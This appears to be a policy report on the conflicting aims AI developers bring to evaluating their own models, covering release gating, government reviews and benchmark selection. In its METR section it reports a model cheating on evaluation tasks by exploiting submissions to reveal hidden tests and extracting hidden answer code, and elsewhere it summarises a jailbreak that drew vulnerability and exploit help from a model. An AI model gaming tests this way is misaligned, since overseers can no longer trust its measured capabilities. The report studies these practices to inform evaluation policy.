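# What AI developers want from evaluations of their own models, and how those aims conflict

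## What an evaluation is and what the developer wants from it

An evaluation of an AI model is a test of what the model can do, or how it behaves, that helps someone make a decision about it. In *Paradigms of AI Evaluation*, Burden, Tešić and colleagues (2025) similarly define evaluation as measuring and anticipating how AI systems behave "to inform decisions about their use". In the simplest evaluations, the evaluator asks the model hundreds of questions and counts the right answers, as in a school exam. In newer ones, the model works as an agent, using tools over many steps, and the evaluator checks whether it finishes a piece of software or breaks into a practice network. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. A dangerous-capability test checks whether a model could give serious help with harm such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon.

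The developer, the company that built the model, tests it first and largely controls who else may test it before release. It can gain four things from testing: permission to release the model (approval), scores that set the model apart from its rivals (differentiation), recognition for responsible conduct (reputation), and knowledge of the model's flaws (learning). A test that serves one of these aims can serve another poorly, and sometimes harm it.

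### One evaluation, step by step

METR, a nonprofit that measures how much AI models can do on their own, published an evaluation of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 (METR, 2026). METR wrote down nearly every step, including the awkward ones.

Outside safety testing depends on companies' voluntary cooperation, as Axios reported in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Developers ask outside testers for different kinds of work. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, distinguishes outsiders who check the developer's own tests, outsiders who apply their own methods, and specialists who supply expertise the company lacks. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors and does not make payment depend on the results, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Some assessors, including METR, decline payment.

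The two sides then agree on what the evaluator can access and for how long. OpenAI gave METR the finished model and a second version that METR calls "railfree", both through an API, the connection over which one program sends requests to another. METR could also read the raw chain of thought, the text the model writes for itself while it works on a problem. OpenAI also provided a set-up guide for its coding software and new answers to a questionnaire. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement. It had ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5, a model from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic (METR, 2026). For OpenAI's GPT-5, the longest continuous access any outside evaluator got before release was between two and three weeks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025).

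The next step is elicitation, the effort to get the model's best performance through prompts, tools, extra training and repeated tries. It matters because a model's score depends on how the model is run. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites hacking tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which raising the model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the largest budget. The harness, the software around the model that gives it tools and memory and lets it retry, can also change the result. Developers therefore have to choose how much effort to put into elicitation, and their aims can conflict over that choice.

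METR then ran its suite of software tasks, which measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which the model succeeds half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated at a higher rate than any public model METR had evaluated with the same harness. In one task it included exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

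The estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored the cheating attempts. Counting them as failures, METR's usual rule, gave about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, which is too wide to be informative. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust, but it still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules on dangerous capabilities. For that conclusion, METR relied on the long-term trend in AI and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied.

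That dependence is common. METR (2026) based its assessment of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 mainly on background trends and on what Anthropic provided: scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. An evaluator's own tests can also be too easy to show the limit of a model's abilities. METR (2026) gave the earlier Claude Mythos 5 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, but could not use the results to put an upper limit on what the model could do. For such cases, Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends two questions from laboratory science: what did the experimenters measure, and what claims does that support?

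OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's text before publication. METR had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential material, and says it changed no conclusions because of their review. It also says that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information, and that readers should not treat the exercise as formal oversight. Anthropic's terms are similar. The company could review and edit the summary that METR (2026) wrote on Claude Mythos 5.2 before it went into the system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and safeguards. In a deeper study published the same month, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

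Finally, the developer may respond to the results. Anthropic held back Claude 3.7 Sonnet for ten days when its staff could not settle whether the model was safe, according to a second-hand account by Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site. OpenAI changed how it tested gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, after outside reviewers criticised the method. It published which recommendations it had adopted and explained why it had rejected the rest.

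### Who runs the tests and who reads them

An evaluator is whoever designs or runs the test, and these may be different people. For example, a government can write a test that a company then runs on itself. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) says the line between designing and running a test is sometimes blurred.

The developer's own staff do much of the evaluation work. Among outsiders, private firms such as Gray Swan write benchmarks and publish results for each model. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* uses held-out tests, whose questions are kept private so that developers cannot train on them. Nonprofits such as METR also evaluate models. METR is funded by donations, though the companies it evaluates also give it free access and tokens. Academic evaluators include Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues at Stanford, who ran five safety benchmarks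 on 24 models in *HELM Safety* (2024). Britain and the United States have government institutes that evaluate models. Rival developers can also test each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with their public models in the summer of 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025). An outsider who works inside the developer with access like an employee's is called an embedded evaluator.

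Anyone can test a model once it is on sale, but before that an outsider needs the developer's consent. This may help explain why most of the fifteen evaluation reports in METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* came from partnerships with developers. METR worked on three reports about Chinese models without the developer's involvement.

The readers want different things from the same page. Buyers want to know which model to use, and Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a safety index in December 2026 partly to help them choose. Investors can compare test results with Anthropic's share prospectus. Regulators look for compliance. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them to find and reduce "systemic risks". Journalists look for a story, and sometimes report the uncertainty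 well. The technology site eWeek (2026), for example, put METR's caveat about the scoring of GPT-5.6 Sol in its headline.

### Four aims in one company

Approval concerns a yes-or-no decision about whether a model may go on sale or stay on sale. The audience is a regulator, an official whose informal consent the company needs, or the executives who apply the company's own release rules. A gating test is one whose result settles that decision. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, reports that the company judged the model able to help with known chemical and biological weapons but not with novel ones, and released it with the expanded biological safeguards already used on two other models.

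When a developer uses evaluations to differentiate its model, the person deciding is a customer choosing between models, or an investor. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives them a price per million tokens and a list of achievements from prerelease testing, including a formalised proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Buyers may give scores more weight than they deserve. *More than Marketing?* (2024), a study based on interviews with practitioners, concluded that most benchmarks offer limited help with practical deployment decisions.

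Evaluations that serve a developer's reputation have a wider and less defined audience, which includes customers, governments, staff and the public. These groups make different kinds of decisions, such as whether to renew a contract, how strict a law to write or where to work. OpenAI acknowledges this motive when it says that it invites outside experts partly to "foster trust" in its evaluations and safeguards.

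The researchers who train the model and the engineers who build its safeguards use evaluations to learn what to repair. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) covers both learning and approval in one sentence, which says that evaluations inform whether a model is ready to deploy, which safeguards to deploy with it, and where to focus the next round of safety training and research.

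Earlier lists of purposes partly overlap with these four. NTIA's *Purpose of Evaluation* (2024), from the US telecommunications agency, lists internal improvement, assurance to outsiders and checking claims, but not selling. Burden and colleagues include selling. They say that companies that deploy AI care at once about competitive advantage, suitability for release, safety and brand. They assign the search for understanding to "researchers", but they count company employees as researchers when those employees do scientific work, so a single firm can have every motive on their list.

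A developer cannot earn revenue from a model it may not release, or from one that nobody prefers or trusts, and it cannot build a better successor without knowing the current model's faults. Different departments may each be responsible for one of these concerns, with policy staff handling approval, sales staff differentiation, communications staff reputation and researchers learning. This division is plausible, but the public evidence for it is limited to a few examples, such as the communications staff who had to clear METR's report. Anthropic placed its Frontier Red Team, which studies AI-related cybersecurity risks, in a unit under its head of public benefit, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches an institute to tackle AI risks* (2026). The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) urged better coordination between Google DeepMind's safety team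 and Google's policy team, which implies that the two were not fully coordinated.

The same testing can serve several aims. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5 says that external testing agreed with the company's own finding that the model was far from replacing its research staff, which bears on the decision to release it. METR did outside testing on that subject, and its summary says the work was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. The two statements are compatible, but a hurried reader could easily mistake METR's exploratory work for verification of compliance.

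### What each aim favours

If a developer cared about only one of the four aims, its choice of test would depend on which one. The entries below are predictions based on incentives, which the evidence may confirm or refute. In the last column, an adverse finding is a result that points to a safety problem in an identified model or company.

| Aim | Preferred difficulty | Elicitation effort | Timing | Comparability with rivals | Publicity |
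|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | A known pass mark within reach; for dangerous capabilities, tasks the model will probably fail | No more than the approver demands | Shortly before release, with a fixed end date | Low, unless a similar rival is already on sale | The approver sees the result; others need not |
| Differentiation | Hard enough to spread the models out, with the developer's own near the top | As much as possible for its own model | Launch day | High wherever it leads | As wide as possible for good scores |
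| Reputation | Demanding in the eyes of outsiders, but passable | Enough to withstand critics | At launch and after incidents | Moderate: tests that respected rivals also take | Wide for the fact of testing, guarded for adverse findings |
| Learning | Hard enough that the model fails | The maximum, including determined attacks | From early in training until well after release | Low against rivals, high against its own earlier models | Little; details go to those who can fix the fault |

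The first row looks odd because a model passes a dangerous-capability test when it cannot do the task. A developer that wants only approval therefore has reason to welcome a hard test and little effort to get the model to do the task. OpenAI's playbook instead advises evaluators to use the strongest credible set-up when they make claims about capability, and calls avoidable under-elicitation "a measurement failure". This is some evidence against the prediction, but not much, since a company guarding its reputation would publish the same advice. Settling the question requires looking at what developers do in practice.

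Some entries in the table follow from how measurement works, regardless of anyone's motives. To find the most a model can do, an evaluator should fit the harness to that model. To compare two models fairly, the evaluator should hold the tasks, scoring and budget fixed and choose the harnesses in advance. Tuning a separate harness for every task and every system would come closest to doing both, but OpenAI describes this as impractical for now.

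The aims often agree. A capable, safe model with results that outsiders believe will win its developer permission, customers and goodwill, and if the results are believable because the test was sound, engineers can use them too. Safeguards can also widen the market. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, and the company can offer Fable to everybody because of its extra protections. An adverse finding doesn't always hurt the developer, either. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour and shared the incidents, because a company that catches such faults is more likely to catch worse ones.

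This report is about conflicts among a developer's own aims, in which the company itself bears both the gain and the loss. These conflicts can arise even when nobody is trying to mislead anyone. They differ from the conflict of interest between developer and public that people usually worry about when companies test their own products, where the company profits from a lenient test and other people bear the risk. Thurnherr and colleagues list that conflict of interest among the main difficulties in deciding who should develop evaluations.

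Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without the additional safeguards it applies in production, and the results show how such a conflict can begin. Of the models compared, Opus 5.5 helped most often with legitimate and dual-use security work and refused malicious requests least often. A customer who uses the model to find network vulnerabilities will like the first result, while an official worried about cyberattacks will notice the second. Anthropic's researchers need both. Independent scoring would make the results easier to believe, but it would not change which of Anthropic's audiences like them.

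## Tests that decide whether a model may be released

In late 2026 a developer may need several approvals for a new model. The US government tests some models before release, and in June it used export controls to force two off the market. The European Commission can act against a model that is already on sale. Developers also have their own release rules. These regulators and developers use different criteria, and only some of them publish theirs.

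### Where approval comes from

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests models that developers choose to hand over. OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements with it in August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute. The agreements give CAISI no power to stop a release. Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, doubted that the president could make this testing compulsory. They considered three statutes, including the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial supplies for national defence, and found that none fitted well.

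President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), added a second route. It covers only what models can do in cyberattack and defence. It directs officials to build a classified benchmark and set a threshold on it. The director of the National Security Agency then decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model". The developer of a covered model can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. The public usually gets a model after those partners do, so the delay before public release can exceed 30 days, as the law firm Fenwick points out in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*.

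Officials finished the framework within their 60-day deadline. According to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026), the benchmarks and thresholds are classified, while the framework is unclassified but unpublished. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three unnamed people who said the framework would not apply to models whose weights anyone can download. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the text. According to *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), the government replied in October that it would withhold all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total, including a seven-page framework dated 31 July. One exemption it claimed for the framework is for classified information, which seems inconsistent with the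 August description of the framework as unclassified.

The European Union's AI Act does not require a developer to get permission before releasing a general-purpose model. But since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties on such models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer can therefore lose the right to offer a model in Europe after launch, and the tests it ran before launch may become evidence in the case.

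A developer applying its own release rules sets the threshold, designs the test and judges the result. OpenAI reported in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that the model did not cross the "Critical" threshold for cyber capability in its Preparedness Framework. In tests on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, the model found bugs and some building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack on its own "under the conditions tested". OpenAI acknowledged that benchmark thresholds "cannot capture every way a model may be used", and gave this as one reason for releasing the model in phases.

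### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026, a week after the executive order. Like their 5.2 successors, the two shared one underlying model. Anthropic put Fable, which had the stronger safeguards, on general sale and offered Mythos only to selected partners for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private organisations and the company's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch. None of them found a universal jailbreak, meaning a technique that gets a model to help with a wide range of forbidden requests.

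On 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those in the United States and those on Anthropic's staff. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the directive came from the Commerce Department. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

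The letter did not specify the danger. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic complied but objected that applying the same standard to every company would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It added that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts".

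Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gave a fuller account. The evidence came from researchers at Amazon, whose cloud service sells access to Anthropic's models. They had got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that showed how to exploit one. Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models. Weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the exploit code, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. It also reported that government researchers at CAISI had tested Fable's old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", but this too is Anthropic's account.

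On 26 June the Commerce Department cleared Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, in a letter that did not mention any change for Fable (Fortune, 2026). The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day, 19 days after the directive. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026).

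Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens for dangerous requests. It blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding, which interrupts customers. Anthropic regarded the behaviour it had fixed as ordinary defensive work. A researcher choosing which fault to fix next would probably have picked a different one.

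No gating test led to the withdrawal. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) notes that the directive came before the government could have begun the order's classified testing. The government had taken part in weeks of testing before launch, but a single report from another company outweighed that testing.

### The limits on GPT-5.6

OpenAI was then about to launch the GPT-5.6 family, and METR evaluated its strongest model, Sol, that month. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the White House's cyber policy and science policy offices had asked the company to limit the initial release to a small set of government-approved partners. According to Axios, this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

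OpenAI agreed, and opened a preview the next day to about 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved the participants, while OpenAI said only that their participation "has been shared with the government". The company said that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users, businesses and cyber defenders. It agreed to the request because it thought this was the surest way to a broad release within weeks. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling the limited launch "bad news". It also cites an Axios report of 8 July that the administration had approved the broad launch.

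The delay was somewhat useful to OpenAI, which planned to check during the preview whether legitimate users could finish normal work with the new safeguards, and to reduce unnecessary blocks before the wider release. But OpenAI had wanted to launch openly, and its own threshold did not prevent that.

### Voluntary testing or licensing in disguise

The administration describes its framework as voluntary, and the order supports this. It states that nothing in the relevant section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting, and it sets no penalty for developers that don't take part. On paper, a developer could also release a model over the government's objections after the 30 days. The government used separate export powers in its action against Anthropic, and a Commerce Department spokesman described the partial clearance of Mythos as protecting both America's lead in AI and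 its security.

Critics on the left and the right say the government is in effect licensing AI models. The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, argues that no single step creates a licensing system but that together they do, since the president's officials now decide what standard a model must meet, who sees it early and when the public gets it. It accepts, though, that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026), from the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the arrangement "a licensing system in disguise" and in some ways worse than formal licensing. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, must decide whether to approve medicines on technical grounds tied to specific risks. Londoño wants any restriction on a model to come at least with published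 reasons and a chance to appeal. In Fable's case, the company negotiated in private, and the public learned of the alleged jailbreak from the press.

The two sides are partly talking about different acts, since giving the government a model to test is legally voluntary and the directive of 12 June was compulsory. The developer's guess about what will happen if it refuses connects the two. Ball and Frazier left export controls off their list of possible powers in May, and Londoño says the industry could not reasonably have expected them, but after 12 June every developer had to allow for them. Anthropic also had its own experience from February, when the Defense Department labelled it a "supply chain risk" after it refused to drop contract limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. According to the Brennan Center, a federal judge found the label unconstitutional. Allies of the administration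 deny that this dispute played any part in the action against Fable.

OpenAI cooperated two weeks later, as a company would under a licensing system. But a company that wanted goodwill from officials who were still writing the rules would also have cooperated, so this does not settle the argument. A developer that refused to cooperate and released its model anyway would provide better evidence. Still, "licensing" seems the more useful description for predicting how companies will design and schedule their tests, because a cautious company would plan as though it needed the government's consent.

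### What a developer wants from a gate

A company that needs approval wants to know the standard in advance, because it cannot plan for case-by-case intervention. When Anthropic announced on 30 June that Fable would return, it called for rules "codified in strong regulation and applied equally" to all developers of the most advanced models. By late June, some people in the industry missed the kind of regulation they had under President Biden, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026).

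Keeping the pass mark secret has the same drawback. The reason for withholding test questions does not apply to the pass mark, because an examiner can publish it without revealing any questions. However, a developer that knows the exact pass mark can stop improving its safeguards once it is comfortably above it.

It also wants the gate to be narrow. The order's gate covers only cyber capability, which leaves biological weapons and loss of control to other testing and to the company's own rules. The way an approver grades findings can also narrow the gate. Anthropic is drafting a scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The current proposal has four criteria: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily someone could find it.

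Amazon's finding would score low on the first of these criteria, because weaker models could do the same things. The criterion is sensible, since blocking help that people can get elsewhere protects hardly anyone. But it favours the company that proposed it, and it becomes more permissive over time. Every new release adds to the existing tools, so a jailbreak that scores high this year may score low next year while being just as harmful.

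Bargaining over the order was mainly about how much time the government would get. A draft in May allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials pushed for 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order Trump signed allows 30. A short window limits how much effort testers can put into eliciting a model's capabilities, and the order does not settle what happens if they run out of time. *Certified Safe* (2024) describes how American drug law dealt with the same problem. A 1938 act gave the FDA 60 days to refuse an unsafe drug, and Congress extended this to 180 days in 1962, after thalidomide had caused birth defects.

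Finally, a developer wants no surprises from the approver's test, so it has reason to run the test privately first and to stay in close contact with the people who run it officially. In June Anthropic promised designated government partners expanded early access to its models and safeguards, technical staff to work alongside their testers, computing power for their research, and prompt notice of significant jailbreaks. This should improve the government's testing and make the company less likely to learn of the next problem without warning, by letter. Its researchers, however, want tests that can surprise them, because they learn little from results they already expected.

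### A strict test and a lenient one

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous and that an approver can use either of two tests. The strict test catches 80% of the dangerous models but wrongly fails 20% of the safe ones. The lenient test catches 40% of the dangerous models and wrongly fails 10% of the safe ones.

| | Strict test | Lenient test |
|---|---|---|
| Safe models that pass | 720 | 810 |
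| Dangerous models that pass | 20 | 60 |
| Share of all models that pass | 74% | 87% |
| Share of passing models that are dangerous | 2.7% | 6.9% |
| Safe models that fail | 180 | 90 |
| Dangerous models that fail | 80 | 40 |

A developer that cares only about approval prefers the lenient test, even if it intends no harm, because that test raises its chance of passing from 74% to 87%. Out of 1,000 models, 130 more pass. Of these, 90 are safe and 40 are dangerous, which triples the number of dangerous models on the market from 20 to 60.

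The last two rows help explain why developers contest bad results. Under either test, nine of every 13 models that fail are safe, so a developer that believes its model failed by mistake will be right about 69% of the time. But developers of dangerous models make the same protest, and the approver cannot tell which models are safe without more testing, which developers in a hurry especially want to avoid.

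### When the applicant supplies the evidence

So far the approver has chosen the test, but often the applicant does. *Certified Safe* defines approval regulation as a system in which a firm may not sell a product until a regulator approves it based on experiments that demonstrate its safety, and the firm usually performs those experiments. The report describes what can go wrong when the firm also decides what to test for. In 1937 an American drug company's laboratory cleared a new liquid medicine after checking its flavour, appearance and fragrance, but nobody tested whether it was toxic. The medicine contained a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died.

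The economists Emeric Henry and Marco Ottaviani analysed this kind of relationship in *Research and the Approval Process* (2019), with drug approval as their main application. In their model, an applicant pays for research and gains from approval whether the product is good or bad. The approver gains from approval only if the product is good, and loses if it is bad. Both sides revise their estimate of the product's quality as evidence gradually arrives. An applicant who controls the research stops as soon as the evidence is enough to persuade the approver, because further work would cost money and might produce evidence against the product.

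In the invented example, suppose the approver values releasing a safe model at 1 and releasing a dangerous one at −19. It will approve a model only if the chance of danger is 5% or less, because at 5% the expected gain (0.95 × 1) equals the expected loss (0.05 × 19). Without any test, the risk is 10%, so the approver refuses. A pass on the strict test lowers the risk to 2.7%, so the approver accepts the model. A pass on the lenient test lowers it only to 6.9%, so an approver that understood the test would refuse even the models that passed.

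A developer free to design any test would instead choose one that never fails a safe model and catches just enough dangerous ones to bring the risk among passing models down to 5%. This test would catch about 53 of the 100 dangerous models. Almost 95% of all models would pass, and the approver would accept the result every time. Yet the approver would be no better off than if it had refused every model, because the harm from the 47 dangerous models that passed would cancel the benefit of the 900 safe ones. The strict test would leave it 0.34 better off per model submitted.

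The incentive is realistic, even though no real test is that accurate about safe models. It exists even if nobody falsifies a result. The approver can counter it by committing to a stricter standard in advance, but applicants may then abandon worthwhile research. Henry and Ottaviani found that when research is costly enough, society does best by leaving the decision to the applicant.

How well this fits AI depends on the release test. Under the June order the government runs its own classified benchmark, so the developer does not choose that evidence, but it has much more control over the evidence for its own release rules. *Certified Safe* proposes dividing the work as in aircraft certification, where the regulator specifies each requirement, the developer plans an experiment to meet it, and someone verifies the result. This would at least let the regulator, rather than the developer, decide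 what has to be shown.

A serious counterargument is that a developer will need approval again in a few months, and a company that the approver has caught deceiving it can expect harsher treatment next time. Ball and Frazier give a version of this argument, saying that companies have good reason to accept a short government test because the alternatives are compulsory review or an incident later traced to a capability the company knew about and did not report.

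In the example, suppose an approval is worth 1 to the developer and a dangerous release later causes it a loss of L. On average, the strict test is then worth 0.74 − 0.02L to the developer, and the lenient test 0.87 − 0.06L. The strict test is better for the developer if L is more than 3.25, or the value of about three future approvals. If outsiders discover only half of dangerous releases, this threshold doubles to 6.5.

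Losses of that size are plausible for a company that releases several major models a year. The loss of two flagship models for most of a month over a disputed jailbreak suggests that an approver can impose them. But the same episode exposes a weakness in the argument, because a penalty encourages good behaviour only if it follows real danger. If any alarming report can trigger it, a developer can also protect itself by looking less hard for problems or telling fewer people what it finds.

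### Developers helping to write the bar

Developers can also try to influence the standard. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published an essay proposing a US-led standards body for AI, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that regulates American brokers under federal supervision. By September, the essay had prompted talks between Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about an industry body that would test advanced models before release, according to a CNN report cited by Rubio-Licht (2026) in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*.

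Such a body could give developers most of what they want from a release test: one known standard, testers who understand the technology, and less risk of a sudden order from Washington. The public could benefit too, because developers know things about their models that officials don't, and each has a reason to want its rivals tested properly. OpenAI had to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks after the alarm over another company's model. If one developer's failure can block releases by all of them, a lax standard is dangerous even to the companies whose models pass it.

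One objection is that the largest companies would write rules to suit themselves. Londoño expects regulatory capture from any agency with the power to approve models, and a body founded by developers would be at least as vulnerable to it. The government's framework has already prompted the same worry. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, points out that the big companies have read the rules while open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. The reported exemption for open models would reduce that disadvantage, but small developers who have not seen the framework cannot confirm the exemption.

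Others worry that the body would be too weak. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can spot problems but "can't change companies' behavior" without other tools. These include measurement standards, a way to tell outsiders about failed checks, a duty to fix what the tests find, and a clear division of responsibilities. Without them, Bogen fears a "checkbox exercise". Rubio-Licht adds that a company which fails should have to make its model safe or keep it off the market. An industry body could make that a membership rule, but a company could presumably leave, and only a government could then stop it from releasing the model.

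## Test scores as a selling point

Once a developer is free to release a model, it has to persuade customers to choose that model over others. Few customers can compare models well on their own. A law firm, for example, would have to run several of them on real cases, pay lawyers to check the answers, and repeat the work when new versions came out a few weeks later. Economists call a product or service a "credence good" if buyers cannot judge its quality well even after using it, as with many car repairs. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, apply the term to AI models, whose buyers rely on benchmark scores because they cannot judge quality well themselves.

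Investors look at the same scores. Dave and colleagues describe a loop in which capital flows to developers with high scores, which gives developers more reason to optimise for benchmarks. The programmer Simon Willison wrote in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (2025) that people were judging billions of dollars of investment by the scores on one leaderboard. Neither source measures how many customers or how much money a given lead in scores brings in. Large companies can test models on their own data, so published scores probably matter most to smaller customers and to anyone drawing up a shortlist.

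A developer therefore has a commercial reason to raise its published scores. It can do this by improving the model, but there are easier ways.

### Choosing which tests to report

*SLR-Eval* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for software design, surveys 39 model releases from six large developers between October 2025 and October 2026. The developers reported results on 26 different public coding benchmarks. If two models were equally good at coding and luck decided which one led on each benchmark, each model would lead on about 13. Each company could then truthfully publish a table of ten benchmarks on which its own model scored higher.

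A missing score can have an innocent explanation, but readers cannot tell from the gap alone whether it does. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and other leading models were released without scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, or MATH-500, a set of maths problems, although Indian developers' models get their strongest results on these two tests. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) attributes such gaps partly to saturation, since several leading models already score above 90 on MMLU and the test no longer distinguishes them. A developer may also leave out a test because of its cost or because the result would look bad.

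Developers also choose where their rivals' scores come from. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examines 40 technical reports on models with downloadable weights. In eight, the developer reran the competing models under one set-up. In 22, the developer copied some or all of the comparison scores from other reports, where the test conditions may have differed. Only eight of the 40 reports included any third-party evaluation.

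All this shows that developers have plenty of room to be selective, but not how selective they are. The best counter-evidence comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts many benchmarks on a common scale to estimate each model's overall capability. The study compared the benchmarks on which leading developers had published scores with the rest. If developers were gaming the first group, their models should look more capable on it than on the second. The study found no statistically significant sign of this.

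However, the study would miss some kinds of selection. It put a benchmark in the first group if any leading developer had ever reported a score on it, so the comparison would not show whether a company had picked its ten most flattering results from that group.

### The best of many tries

The best-documented case of selection comes from Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a website where anyone can type a prompt and vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that estimates each AI model's strength from its wins and losses, allowing for the strength of its opponents. On the usual scale for such ratings, a 50-point lead means voters prefer the stronger model about 57% of the time.

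*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) analysed two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. It found that some developers tested many versions of a model privately and published only the score they liked. Meta tested 27 private variants on the main leaderboard in March 2025, just before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on the leaderboard for images. Google tested ten on the main leaderboard between January and March, the small company Reka tested one, and university laboratories tested none.

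Testing many variants raises the best score even if all of them are equally good. Each score contains some luck, because it depends on which visitors happened to vote on which answers. If this luck follows a bell curve, a variant has a 2.3% chance of scoring at least two standard deviations above its true level. The chance that at least one of 27 variants does so is 1 − 0.9772²⁷, or about 46%. Averaged over all possible outcomes, the best of the 27 scores about 2.0 standard deviations too high. (Dave and colleagues use the approximation √(2 ln N), which gives 2.6 for 27 variants and is too high for such small numbers.)

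This can be converted into points using an experiment by Singh and colleagues, who submitted the same model twice under different names without telling Arena. It scored 1052 and 1069, each with a margin of error of about ±21 points. If that is the usual 95% interval, one standard deviation is about 11 points.

| Equally good variants tested | Average excess of the best score, in standard deviations | In Arena points |
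|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 9 |
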